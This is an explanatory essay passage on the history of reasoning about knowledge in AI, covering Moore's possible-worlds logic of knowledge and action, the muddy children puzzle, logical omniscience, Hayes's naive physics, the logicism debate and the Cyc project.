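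## How can a program reason about what others know?

Goad's way of proving ignorance belongs to a general account of knowledge that AI took from philosophy. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and an agent knows whatever holds in every world it cannot rule out. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published the pioneering logic of this kind in 1962. He later restated it using Saul Kripke's idea that a world is possible only relative to another world. Robert Moore, a computer scientist at SRI, then adapted it for programs that plan. He gave the first full version in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) and a revised one in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985).

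### The worlds an agent cannot rule out

Write `K_a p` for "a knows that p", and `poss(a,w,v)` for "in world w, a cannot rule out being in world v". The truth condition for the K operator is:

```
K_a p is true in w   ↔   ∀v ( poss(a,w,v) → p is true in v )
```

Take the nurse who hasn't seen tonight's rota. Suppose the nurse knows that either Smith or Jones is on call, and that only Smith is a specialist in tropical medicine. That leaves two worlds:

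| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor on call is | Smith | Jones |
| "Smith is a specialist" | true | true |
| "The doctor on call is a specialist" | true | false |

The nurse knows that Smith is a specialist, because that is true in both worlds, but doesn't know that the doctor on call is a specialist, because that is false in world 2. A program may swap "Smith" and "the doctor on call" after "the nurse knows that" only if the two expressions refer to the same person in both worlds, and they do so only in the actual one. The account therefore blocks the wrong conclusion without a special rule about names. It also lets the program prove that the nurse does *not* know something, by showing that it is false in world 2.

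Knowing who somebody is works similarly. The nurse knows that *someone* is on call, because each world has a doctor on call. But there is nobody the nurse knows to be on call, because it's a different doctor in each world. Quine had doubted that sentences of the second kind made sense. Here the two kinds differ only in whether "there is a person" comes before or after "in every world". In Moore's version, you know a telephone number if you can identify it by an expression that refers to the same thing in every world, such as the digits 321-1234. Such expressions resemble McCarthy's standard concepts, and it's equally unclear what one would be for a person.

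The truth condition also covers knowledge about knowledge. In both world 1 and world 2, the clerk who wrote the rota can rule out the other world, and so knows who is on call. The nurse therefore knows that the clerk knows. A program can predict from this that the nurse will ring the clerk.

Different assumptions about `poss` give knowledge different properties. If nobody can rule out the world they are in, everything known is true. We can also require that if a can't rule out v, and in v couldn't rule out u, then a can't rule out u. It follows that people who know something know that they know it. Moore rejected the corresponding principle for ignorance, that people who don't know something know that they don't. Someone who wrongly believes that the bank is open doesn't know that it is open, but is unlikely to know that he doesn't know. Moore had apparently changed his mind, since a course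 handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) lists that principle among the axioms of his 1977 version.

### Three muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows how much a program can infer from what people say about their own knowledge. Two children, Ann and Ben, have mud on their foreheads, and a third, Cal, does not. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy, and they all answer at the same time. The children are honest and reason perfectly, and they all know this about one another.

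We can name each world after its muddy children, so AB is the actual world. There are eight worlds at the start, including the one in which nobody is muddy.

| What happens | Worlds this rules out | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The father's announcement | nobody muddy | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC |
| Round 1: all three say no | A, B, C | AB, AC, BC, ABC |
| Round 2: Ann and Ben say yes, Cal says no | AC, BC, ABC | AB |

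In world A, Ann would have seen two clean foreheads in round 1 and concluded that she was the muddy one. Nobody said yes, so the children can rule out A and, for the same reason, B and C.

In round 2, Ann sees that Ben is muddy and Cal is clean, so the world must be B or AB. The first round ruled out B, so she knows that she is muddy. Ben reasons the same way. Cal sees two muddy children, so he can't yet tell whether the world is AB or ABC.

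Cal can tell from the two yeses that he is clean. If all three children had been muddy, each would still have had two worlds left in round 2, and nobody could have said yes. So in round 3 Cal says that he knows.

Without the announcement, the children would never find out whether their own foreheads were muddy, even though every child could already see a muddy one. In each of the eight worlds, every child would still consider two worlds possible, so everyone would say no in every round, and the answers would rule out none of the worlds.

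The announcement changes what the children know about one another. Beforehand, Ann can't rule out B. In B, Ben would see two clean foreheads and couldn't rule out that nobody was muddy. So Ann doesn't know that Ben knows that somebody is muddy. Afterwards, it is common knowledge that somebody is muddy, which means that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

### Moore's theory of knowledge and action

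Looking something up can rule out possible worlds, just as an announcement can, and Moore built this idea into a theory of action. Most planning programs of the time treated their information as complete. Such a program would infer that anyone who can turn a dial can open any safe, because dialing the combination is physically possible and opens the safe.

In STRIPS, one could add "knows the combination" to the preconditions for opening safes, "knows the number" to those for telephoning, and "knows where the place is" to those for pushing a block somewhere. Moore objected that such a list misses the requirement these cases share, that the agent know *which action* to take. He pointed out that even a robot in a world of blocks could be stuck if somebody told it to move their favorite block back to its original position.

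McCarthy and Hayes had touched on the problem in 1969. They introduced a term for a person's *idea* of a safe's combination, and assumed that anyone can dial their own idea of it. If that idea matches the real combination, the person can open the safe. Moore found this too weak. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, anyone who understands dials can dial that, and by the same argument could open the safe without knowing the combination.

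Moore's solution was to treat the possible worlds of the logic of knowledge and the situations of the situation calculus as the same things. His definition of what an agent can do has two parts, given here in simplified notation:

```
can(a, ACT, P)  if  ∃x K_a ( x = ACT  ∧  a's doing x would make P true )

can(a, ACT, P)  if  ∃x K_a ( ACT = "x, then REST"
                             ∧  a's doing x would make can(a, REST, P) true )
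```

The first part means that there is a particular action that a knows to be the one described, and that a knows it will achieve P. The second part covers plans with several steps, where the agent only has to know what to do first and that it will then be able to do the rest.

Suppose Jo wants to open a safe. She knows that the combination is either 11-22-33 or 44-55-66, and that it is written on the paper in front of her.

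| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Dial the combination" means | dial 11-22-33 | dial 44-55-66 |
| After reading the paper, Jo can't rule out | only world 1 | only world 2 |

Jo knows that dialing the combination would open the safe, because that is true in both worlds. But "dialing the combination" refers to a different action in each world, so there is no single action x that she knows to be right. By the first part of the definition, she can't yet open the safe by dialing the combination.

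To work out what reading the paper will do for her, the program needs a rule for how actions change knowledge. The rule for an action e by which agent a learns whether P is true is:

```
poss(a, result(e,w), u)  ↔  ∃v ( poss(a,w,v) ∧ u = result(e,v) )
                            ∧  ( P is true in u  ↔  P is true in result(e,w) )
```

The worlds that a can't rule out afterwards are the results of doing e in the worlds that a couldn't rule out before, except those that conflict with what a has just learned. Here P is "the combination is 11-22-33". If Jo reads the paper in world 1, only the result of reading it in world 1 is left, and "dial the combination" now describes one action that she knows. The same would be true in world 2. So in every world she can't rule out, reading the paper would enable her to open the safe. By the second part of the definition, she can open it by reading the paper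 and then dialing the combination. Neither Jo nor the program has to know beforehand what the paper says.

(With only two candidates, Jo could also just try them. Moore's theory covers this as well, because dialing a number and seeing whether the safe opens is a way of finding out whether the number was right.)

The rule has ↔ rather than a one-way arrow, so it also determines what an agent does *not* learn. If Jo reads a newspaper instead, both worlds remain possible, and the program can prove that she still can't open the safe. But someone has to state at the start that she can't rule out a world with a different combination.

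Moore's other main example was a test with blue litmus paper, which turns red in acid. A program could store the fact that anyone who does the test learns whether the solution is acid, but then a person would have to decide in advance which actions count as tests. Moore wanted the program to work this out itself. Someone who walks in and sees red paper on the table learns nothing about the solution without knowing that the test took place and how the color depends on the acid. From this knowledge, the observed color and the rule above, Moore derived in 28 steps that the person will know that the solution is acid. He also had to assume that the person knows the test leaves the acidity unchanged, since otherwise the person would know only that the solution *had been* acid.

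In 1980 Moore had not yet implemented the system and worked through its examples by hand. It was meant to assess supplied plans, not to invent them. Appelt (1980) used Moore's account in a planner that dealt with several agents, as a step towards programs that plan what to say.

### Logical omniscience

The truth condition has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose that a knows p, and that q follows logically from p. Then:

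1. By the truth condition, p is true in every world that a can't rule out.
2. Since q is true wherever p is true, q is also true in all those worlds. By the truth condition again, a knows q.

So everyone knows every logical consequence of what they know. They also know every truth of logic, since these are true in all worlds. This is the problem of logical omniscience.

Kurt Konolige, a colleague of Moore's at SRI, illustrated the problem in a paper appended to Moore's 1985 report. Two programs are about to play chess. One establishes that the other knows the rules, and infers that it must also know whether White can force a win. The other agrees, and they decide that playing is pointless. Their logic is faultless. Chess is finite, because a game is a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so the rules settle whether White can force a win. But no computer could search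 all the possible games to find out.

Moore compared the assumption to leaving out friction in physics. He thought it should be a default, so that we assume other people can draw any inference we can unless we have information to the contrary. People seem to treat each other this way for short inferences, and it would be enough for the nurse and the safe. It is less suitable for chess or for predicting a child.

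### Agents that miss consequences

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) distinguished the beliefs an agent holds, which he called explicit, from everything that follows from them, which he called implicit. Explicit beliefs have to hold in all the *situations* the agent considers possible. Unlike a possible world, a situation can leave a statement undecided, or support both the statement and its opposite.

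Suppose you explicitly believe that the kettle is on, and that either it is off or it will boil. A situation might support both "it is on" and "it is off" but nothing about boiling. Both of your beliefs hold there, but "it will boil" doesn't, so you needn't believe it. The logic therefore loses one of the most common steps in reasoning, from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". It still allows other steps without limit. For example, anyone who explicitly believes p also believes "p or q", even if q is about something they have never heard of. This also seems a strange explanation for missing the conclusion, because people who forget that the kettle will boil usually just haven't thought about it, and don't suspect that it is both on and off.

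Konolige's own answer replaces possible worlds with a model of the reasoner. He developed it in a 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, and a book two years later. In this model, an agent has a list of basic beliefs, written as sentences, and some rules of inference. It believes whatever it can derive from those beliefs with those rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that follows. If the rules can derive everything that follows, the model gives the same results as possible worlds.

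Konolige tested it on the wise men puzzle, which is related to the muddy children puzzle. A king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three wise men and tells them that at least one dot is white. The first says he doesn't know the color of his own dot, and the second says the same. In the usual version, the third then works out that his is white. In Konolige's version, the third says he doesn't know either, but that he would know if the second were wiser.

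The third man can learn from the second man's answer only if a good reasoner would have answered differently had the dots been different, and the second man is a good reasoner. The second man may never think to suppose that his own dot is black and ask what the first man would then have said. Or he may think of it but decide that the first man's beliefs have nothing to do with his own dot. The deduction model can represent either failing, but a program that uses it needs information about which inferences each person can make, and it will seldom have that information about a stranger.

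Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, kept the worlds and added a second condition. Each agent has a set of sentences that it is aware of, and:

```
K_a p is true in w   ↔   ∀v ( poss(a,w,v) → p is true in v )
                         ∧  p is in a's awareness set in w
```

Someone who has never heard of cholera therefore doesn't even know that a patient either has cholera or doesn't. The sets can contain any sentences, so an agent may know "p and q" without knowing "q and p", unless someone adds a rule against it. Another of their logics treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. One cluster may contradict another, as when a person holds incompatible opinions at work and at home.

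Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares awareness with three other methods: listing what the agent knows, giving the agent an algorithm that computes what it knows, and allowing impossible worlds in which contradictions can be true. For any finite set of sentences, each of the four methods, in its most general form, can represent an agent that knows those sentences and nothing else. This flexibility is also a drawback, because it means that no law about knowledge holds in all such models.

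That is a serious loss for a program that deals with people. If the nurse learns that Smith is on call, the program should conclude that the nurse now knows that the doctor on call is a specialist. Under unrestricted awareness it can't, unless somebody has put that sentence in the nurse's awareness set. Some laws come back if the agent has to consider at least one ordinary world possible, as it must to assign probabilities to worlds. For example, the agent then can't know both a statement and its negation. But the four methods then differ in expressive power, so a designer has to choose between them for each application. Moore's default seems closer to what people do than any of them, although it doesn't indicate which inferences a particular person will miss.

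### Computers, attackers and plans

The method has worked best when the agents are machines rather than people. In a distributed system, several computers work together by exchanging messages. A computer can be said to know whatever is true in every state of the whole system that is consistent with the data it now holds. This definition doesn't assume that the computer draws any conclusions, so logical omniscience is often harmless. The definition is useful for proving what a system can and can't do.

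Suppose two computers must switch to a new database at the same moment, and neither may switch alone. The link between them sometimes loses messages. If the first proposes noon, it doesn't know whether the proposal arrived. The second can confirm, but then it doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived. Each message that gets through adds one more layer of "knows that the other knows", but the computers need common knowledge, which has infinitely many layers. In the 1980s Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that no number of messages over such a link can produce it.

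Omniscience matters again when computation takes a long time. Halpern and Pucella give the example of an attacker who can't factor a large number. The factors follow logically from the number, so under the standard truth condition the attacker already knows them, and any code that depends on keeping them secret looks broken. An analyst of security protocols must determine what the attacker can *compute*, which is one reason to define knowledge by an algorithm. Similarly, some distributed systems could perform optimally only if their computers worked out facts that no known fast algorithm can find.

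Planning that involves reasoning about knowledge is now a field of its own, called epistemic planning. A goal might be that Joe learns Mike's number and Cal doesn't, which rules out announcing it aloud. In 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque added knowledge to Reiter's solution to the frame problem. They treated `poss` as one more fluent, with a successor state axiom much like Moore's rule for informative actions. This works well for one agent, but several agents can have beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. In 2011 Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved that no program can decide, for every problem with several agents, whether a plan exists. Practical planners therefore limit how deeply beliefs can be nested or which kinds of action are allowed.

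### Equivalent descriptions, different intentions

The possible-worlds approach has a second simplification, which is that two sentences true in exactly the same worlds count as the same thing to know, believe or intend. People can know that two sentences are equivalent and still have different attitudes to them. The replies to logical omniscience mostly don't address this, because they explain why someone might fail to notice the equivalence.

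Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, describe a citizen who intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble. Her country's monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so her taxes are paid exactly when her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies. She knows this, but she doesn't intend her money to go on ceremonies. Adding an awareness set wouldn't explain this properly, since she is aware of both descriptions. Khaitovich and Özgün's explanation is that she controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does with the money.

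An earlier theory held that people intend only what bears on the question they are deciding, which here is whether to pay. It represented that question by dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each option, so it still couldn't distinguish some descriptions that are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün add the requirement that what a person intends must be included in the topic of the question they are deciding. Two sentences can have different topics even if they are true in the same worlds.

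The resulting logic keeps some useful laws, such as that if you intend two things you intend both together, and that you never intend both a thing and its opposite. Khaitovich and Özgün also proved that their axioms yield exactly the sentences that are valid under their definitions. So far the logic covers only a single agent, and somebody has to specify what the agent is deciding and which topics belong to that decision. But distinguishing between equivalent descriptions affects predictions. If the monarch cancels the ceremonies, a program that treats equivalent descriptions as one intention will expect the citizen to look for another way to pay for them.

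## Could common-sense knowledge be written down by hand?

A program can use logic to reason from facts, but somebody still has to supply the facts. Reiter's axioms need a complete list of what can unload a gun, and Moore's theory needs a statement of which possibilities about the safe Jo can't rule out. Writing down the facts for a puzzle like these takes a few lines, but in the 1970s nobody knew how many lines it would take to write down the common-sense facts about an ordinary kitchen.

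### The Naive Physics Manifesto

In his "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978, Patrick Hayes, who had developed the situation calculus with McCarthy, called for a formal theory of what untrained people know about the physical world. *The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998) quotes the manifesto's four requirements. The theory should cover the whole range of everyday physical phenomena, in reasonable detail, within a single formal framework. It should also be dense, with many facts for each concept, because a symbol gets its meaning from the facts that connect it to other symbols. If a program's only fact about `inside` is that nothing is inside itself, the symbol could just as well mean "next to".

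Hayes expected the concepts to form clusters, such as liquids, support, measuring scales, and forces and movements. Each member of a committee would formalize one cluster, and the committee would meet from time to time to fit the results together. Nobody would write a program to use the theory until it was largely complete. Hayes thought that programs did harm at this stage because their builders make small compromises in representation to get them to run in a reasonable time, and then conclude from a program's success that its representation must be right.

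According to Davis, Hayes took no position on whether programs should reason by proving theorems from his axioms, though many readers thought he was saying they should. The axioms were meant to relate to a program as the definition of a programming language relates to a compiler, the program that translates the language into machine instructions. The definition determines which translations are correct, but the compiler doesn't have to contain anything that resembles the definition.

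### The overflowing bath

Hayes tackled liquids himself in a paper he circulated in 1979 and published in 1985. Liquids don't fit easily into a logic of objects. A block is the same block wherever you put it, but the water in a jug can become the water in six glasses, and then part of a puddle. Davis (2010) explains in *Pouring Liquids* that Hayes's main idea was to treat a region of space that changes over time as an object, which he called a history. When a bath overflows, for example, there is one history for the water in the bath, another for the water falling down the side, and a third for the puddle on the floor.

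Hayes also classified the states a liquid can be in. It can be in bulk or divided, like a mist. It can be still, moving lazily or moving energetically, like a fountain. It can be supported or unsupported, and it can fill a space or lie close to a surface. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, of which Hayes considered 15 physically possible.

The bath was one of Hayes's two worked examples, and Davis found that the logic can't handle it. Hayes's axioms assume that almost every history occupies one fixed piece of space for as long as it lasts. This suits a full bath with the tap off, but the water in a filling bath takes up more and more space, and a puddle spreads. The axioms also imply that water falls straight down once it passes the edge, whereas real water lands some distance from the bath. Hayes never stated the bath problem as a set of logical premises, which probably hid these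 flaws from him and his readers. Trying to run the example on a computer would have forced him to state the premises, so the episode counts against his advice to leave programs until later.

Davis's own theory repairs part of this. It lets one prove that some of the liquid in a pitcher ends up in a pail, given a rough description of the pitcher, the pail and how somebody moves the pitcher. The theory leaves out splashes, sponges, floating objects, evaporation and freezing, and it gives wrong answers about liquid flowing down a channel. Three decades after the manifesto, Davis had no program that could draw such conclusions in a reasonable time, even for this one cluster.

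McCarthy agreed with Hayes's general aim but thought that basing everything on histories made most physical reasoning needlessly cumbersome. Few others took part. The committee never met, and in 1998 Davis could think of little more than a dozen researchers who had done work of this kind. He attributed this mainly to the size of the project, but also thought its target was unclear. Hayes told him about a two-hour debate over whether a picture hanging on a wall is "in" the room.

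It's also hard to choose how general the stored facts should be. Bakers know that rolling the dough thinner gives more cookies. A program could store that fact directly, or derive it from the facts that rolling doesn't change the dough's volume, that volume is area times average thickness, and that more shapes fit on a larger area. These general facts also explain why a can of paint covers a small wall more thickly than a large one, but they seem less like what a baker thinks.

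Davis therefore recommended a more modest target. A researcher would pick a small "microworld", such as rigid objects that move without overlapping, collect inferences that everyone finds obvious, and build any theory that justifies them. According to a later survey, *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, researchers have done considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology, though much remains unknown. But they know little about how to represent everyday knowledge of biology or social institutions.

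### McDermott's change of mind

In 1986 Drew McDermott, who co-devised the Yale shooting problem, circulated "A Critique of Pure Reason". The journal *Computational Intelligence* published the paper with replies in 1987. In it, McDermott attacked what he called the logicist position, whose supporters, according to Reichgelt (1987), included Hayes, McCarthy, Moore "and indeed Drew McDermott himself".

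McDermott still agreed that programs need a great deal of knowledge. Logicists add that people can and should write this knowledge down before they write the programs. The symbols then need a meaning that doesn't depend on any program, and McDermott knew of only one candidate, the standard semantics of logic, in which symbols stand for objects and relations. Without a program, the only way to tell whether the written facts are the right ones is to look at what can be deduced from them. Hayes's plan therefore makes sense only if a large part of everyday reasoning is deduction, or close to it, and McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions".

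McDermott used everyday examples. People act on plans without proving that they will work. Somebody who finds an empty soda cup and works out how it got that way isn't deducing the answer, because the evidence fits more than one story. To judge whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, a program needs facts about wire, holes and bending, and a way to find those facts among all the others it stores. One could add another theory about how to use the facts, but McDermott thought it would have to be so elaborate that "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

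David Israel of SRI replied in *On McDermott's First Critique* (Israel, 1987). He wanted to settle first what logicism was, and thought McDermott "too reasonable a fellow" to have turned against logic altogether. McCarthy answered in more detail in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He granted that explaining the soda cup takes something besides deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He argued that when people plan, they do something very like proving that the plan will work, but within a simplified model of the situation. Deciding that the model fits the world well enough takes other kinds of reasoning too.

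Reiter's method for the frame problem shows how far McCarthy's answer can be pushed. If a program has a complete list of the ways a cup can become empty, it can treat the explanation as a deduction:

```
full(cup, s) ∧ ¬full(cup, do(a,s))  →  a = drink ∨ a = spill ∨ a = leak
```

If the table is dry, the program can rule out spilling and leaking and conclude that somebody drank the soda. Each step is valid, but the conclusion depends on a list of possibilities that someone wrote, and the list omits evaporation, a dog drinking the soda and a person pouring it down the sink. One can turn almost any inference into a deduction by adding enough premises. The practical question is whether people can find premises that are true enough and general enough to be worth writing down.

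*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft in McCarthy's files, argues that the important question is which inferences people *can usefully* carry out by deduction. Someone who has never studied geometry can simply see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but mathematicians have also made that step a deduction. The draft adds that each such success took many years of "painfully slow progress", and that everyday physics would be no exception. This is a fair answer to McDermott in principle, but it offers little hope of writing down the whole of everyday physics soon.

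McCarthy also reported that his group had already found two new solutions to the shooting problem. He wrote that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who tried to express general common-sense knowledge in a communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic. The bet didn't cover knowledge that nobody writes in a formal language, the kind that language models later learned from text.

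Jon Doyle, then at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly agreed with McDermott. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1987), he argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so one should ask whether it is *rational*. Any set of beliefs has endless valid consequences, nearly all of them useless. Which ones are worth deriving depends on what the agent wants, so two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose" because of their different motives. On this view, a default such as "birds fly" is a preference for assuming that a given bird flies. But Doyle thought McDermott gave up too much, because people can still describe a program's knowledge before they build it, as long as they also describe its preferences and plans. This seems right, though it makes the job larger, since Hayes had asked only for the facts.

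In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of Xerox PARC objected to describing the knowledge before building a program. Much of what experts know, they argued, is in no textbook and seems too obvious to them to mention. In their experience, the way to find it is to build a program, show an expert where it does something stupid, and ask the expert what it was missing. They also doubted that one could simply collect facts and leave a general method to combine them. They wrote that "it takes knowledge to add knowledge", because somebody has to decide where each new piece belongs.

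### Nilsson's defense and Birnbaum's answer

Nilsson defended the logical approach at an MIT workshop in June 1987. In the draft of his chapter, *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1987), he conceded that logic contributes nothing to the hardest part of the work, which is deciding what objects and relations to describe. But anyone who stores knowledge as statements faces the same difficulty, whatever notation they use.

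Nilsson argued that whether a program should use deduction depends on how uncertain its designer is about the world. A set of sentences usually fits many possible arrangements of the world. If the designer has no idea which arrangement is the actual one, the program should use deduction, which yields only conclusions that hold in all of them. If the designer thinks some arrangements are likelier but can't describe them fully, the program can use a riskier method such as circumscription. Nilsson also gave an example of deduction producing a generalization. If a program already has the facts that all emeralds are the same color and that nothing has two colors, it can deduce from seeing one green emerald that all emeralds are green.

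He replied to McDermott that if logic is inadequate because its general statements have exceptions, the languages of science are inadequate too, since scientific theories also turn out to be false. McCarthy's notes suggest a weakness in this comparison. Someone who drops a barometer from a roof and times its fall can calculate the building's height from *s* = ½*gt*², so a fall of three seconds means about 44 meters. But they need ordinary common sense to recognize that the formula applies, and they have to do this without a clear boundary around the situation.

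In *Rigor mortis*, a reply to Nilsson, Lawrence Birnbaum credited the logicists with drawing attention to the content of knowledge, but denied that anyone could describe that content without considering its use (Birnbaum, 1991). His best evidence came from QA3, an early program by Cordell Green that combined the situation calculus with automatic theorem proving. Whether QA3 solved harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, depended on how Green had formulated the axioms. A program can find a solution with one formulation and fail with another that is logically equivalent.

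Birnbaum also pointed out that people's beliefs contradict one another. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one contradictory entry would make an entire knowledge base useless. Nilsson had suggested keeping separate theories for separate circumstances, as physicists do with waves and particles. Birnbaum replied that "useful in certain circumstances" means useful for certain purposes, which was the dependence on use that logicists wanted to avoid. As Birnbaum understood it, McCarthy proposed at the workshop attaching an abnormality condition to every belief, combining all the theories and minimizing the abnormalities. That would restore consistency, but nobody would know what the combined theory implied. Experts had failed to foresee the consequences of the handful of axioms in the shooting problem, and a common-sense knowledge base would need millions.

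Birnbaum recommended drafting the knowledge, writing a rough program, and improving both together, which he thought everybody did in practice. He added that it was still worth pretending one could describe knowledge independently of its use, because such attempts had produced important work.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the largest such attempt in 1984. As a researcher at Stanford, he had written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that discovered mathematical ideas and unusual designs for a war-game fleet. Both produced promising results at first but then stopped producing new ones, and Lenat concluded that a program can't learn much unless it starts with a lot of knowledge. An American industry consortium, set up out of fear of Japanese competition, funded his project, Cyc (short for "encyclopedia"). It was based in Austin, Texas, and became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994.

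Lenat's staff read newspapers, novels and advertisements and wrote down what the writers had taken for granted. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives the example of a sentence reporting that George Bush is in Washington. Readers assume that his foot is in Washington too, but a program needs to be given that information. Cyc's formal language, CycL, is an extension of first-order logic written with many parentheses. Slightly simplified, three assertions might look like this:

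```
(isa Fleur Person)
(genls Person Mammal)
(implies (isa ?X Person)
         (thereExists ?Y (mother ?X ?Y)))
```

Here `isa` relates a thing to a class it belongs to, `genls` relates a class to a more general class, and names that begin with a question mark are variables. The last assertion means that every person has a mother. The software can conclude from these lines that Fleur is a mammal and has a mother, even if nobody has entered who her mother is.

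Cyc deals with contradictions much as Nilsson had suggested. Its assertions are divided among contexts called microtheories, and the relation `ist` means "is true in":

```
(ist RealWorld     (not (thereExists ?X (isa ?X Vampire))))
(ist DraculaStory  (isa Dracula Vampire))
```

Without the contexts, the second assertion would imply that there is a vampire, which contradicts the first. With them, the software draws conclusions in one context at a time, so it can answer questions about the novel without concluding that vampires really exist. A context can also inherit assertions from more general ones, so nobody has to tell the software separately that water is wet in the novel. But somebody has to decide which context each assertion belongs in. One of the magazine's examples of a Cyc assertion is that people who die stay dead. The novel's context can't inherit that assertion unless the software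 treats it as a default and makes an exception for vampires.

By 2002, according to Stanford Magazine, Cyc had 1.5 million assertions and had taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work. The whole project reportedly produced about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The average cost per assertion therefore fell from about $40 to about $7.

Lenat expected that once people had "primed the pump" by entering some knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text, and eventually by designing its own experiments. In 2002 he predicted that it would underlie almost all the applications people run on computers. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk given 22 years into the project, he described Cyc as complete enough to acquire more and more knowledge itself, so that his staff could mostly stop extending it by hand.

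Military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of Cycorp's funding until 2010, and since 2016 all of it has come from commercial work. Its known commercial products are more conventional. They combine data from different sources, retrieve information and apply expert rules. Larger companies such as IBM and Oracle offer similar services, and there is no public evidence that everyday knowledge gave Cycorp an advantage over them.

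### Did Cyc fail?

Cyc failed by the standard of Lenat's own predictions. He expected its knowledge to make it a fast learner, but after four decades there is no sign that it has. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, one of the few independent experts to test Cyc, did so in a short session in 1994. He found that it contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, but not that people die without food. Pratt thought that more facts wouldn't help and that researchers should improve the reasoning instead. Lenat replied that his critics were waiting for a formula for human thought that would fit on a T-shirt.

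The other view is that nobody outside the company ever tested Cyc properly. Cycorp kept most of the knowledge base private, and Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, though it won a competition for intelligent databases that the US Defense Department held in 1998. A free version, OpenCyc, was planned to start with about 60,000 assertions, 4% of the total at the time, and later closed. In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler that lacked everyday knowledge, and answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." Thirty years later, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the field still had no conclusive answer.

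These views are compatible because they concern different claims. The claim that enough hand-written knowledge would set off rapid learning failed a long and expensive test. Whether such knowledge would improve ordinary software has had almost no public testing, largely because of Cycorp's secrecy. But several of the uses Lenat originally had in mind, including translation, speech recognition and grammar checking, have improved enormously without Cyc, so that question matters less than it seemed to in 1984, whatever a test would have shown.

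### Knowledge bases after Cyc

Other people built simpler shared knowledge bases that were more widely used. Google's knowledge graph and Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, record relations between particular people, places and organizations. They are useful for looking up who is married to whom, but mostly leave out the kind of everyday facts Cyc was built to hold. ConceptNet contains such facts, for example that people use a knife for cutting, but it stores each one as two concepts and a link between them. Chaudhri and colleagues consider this too limited for general knowledge. A single link can't easily express that a knife cuts bread only if somebody moves it, or that a plastic knife won't cut a frozen loaf.

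Lenat returned to the subject in his last paper, written in 2023 with the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI system should have, including explaining its conclusions, reasoning about contexts and withdrawing a conclusion when new facts overturn it. They thought language models were fluent but unreliable, and proposed combining them with Cyc, which they considered reliable but hard to talk to. Cyc could check a model's answers and supply it with true statements to learn from, and the model could translate between English and CycL and suggest new assertions. Lenat died in August 2023, a month after the paper came out. Tudor and colleagues have since added two abilities to the list and argued that s(CASP), the goal-directed form of answer set programming, can provide them all with much simpler machinery than Cyc's.

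More than 50 researchers discussed a fresh start at a workshop in 2025. Chaudhri and colleagues, including Genesereth and Lifschitz, wrote up the resulting plan. They want an open collection of knowledge modules that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. People could inspect every module, see where its contents came from and read in which contexts they hold. The intended users include robot builders, who now write everyday knowledge from scratch for each project, and builders of fact-checking systems. Rules that are already clearly stated, such as those for calculating income tax, are obvious candidates for early modules.

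The plan avoids some of the earlier mistakes. Unlike Cyc, the collection would be available to anyone, and a module would be judged partly by whether it improves performance on real tasks, a test Hayes wanted to put off. The plan is also meant to depend less on a few unusually gifted people, with Hayes and Davis given as examples. Contributors would first list the concepts a subject needs, then write rough axioms for all of them, and make the axioms more exact in later rounds.

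Some old difficulties remain. "Contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "wine contains alcohol", and existing theories give a program no good way to tell from context which meaning a speaker intends. Knowledge written in one formal language is also hard to move into another, so modules built by different groups may not work together. The plan calls for researchers to agree on shared conventions rather than spend time arguing about the ideal notation. Someone would still have to write the axioms. Language models might be able to draft them for people to check, but Chaudhri and colleagues noted that researchers had hardly begun to explore this.

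## Did learning from text supply everyday knowledge?

By the 2010s, so much text was online that several groups wrote programs to collect everyday knowledge from it, instead of entering it by hand as Cyc's staff had done. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) surveyed the results. A program called KnowItAll looked for phrases like "pianists such as ..." and stored the names that followed as pianists. Another, the Never-Ending Language Learner, had been running since 2010 and had collected 89 million candidate facts, about two million of them with high confidence. It had recently recorded, with 99.6% confidence, "Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch" as the name of a single scientist.

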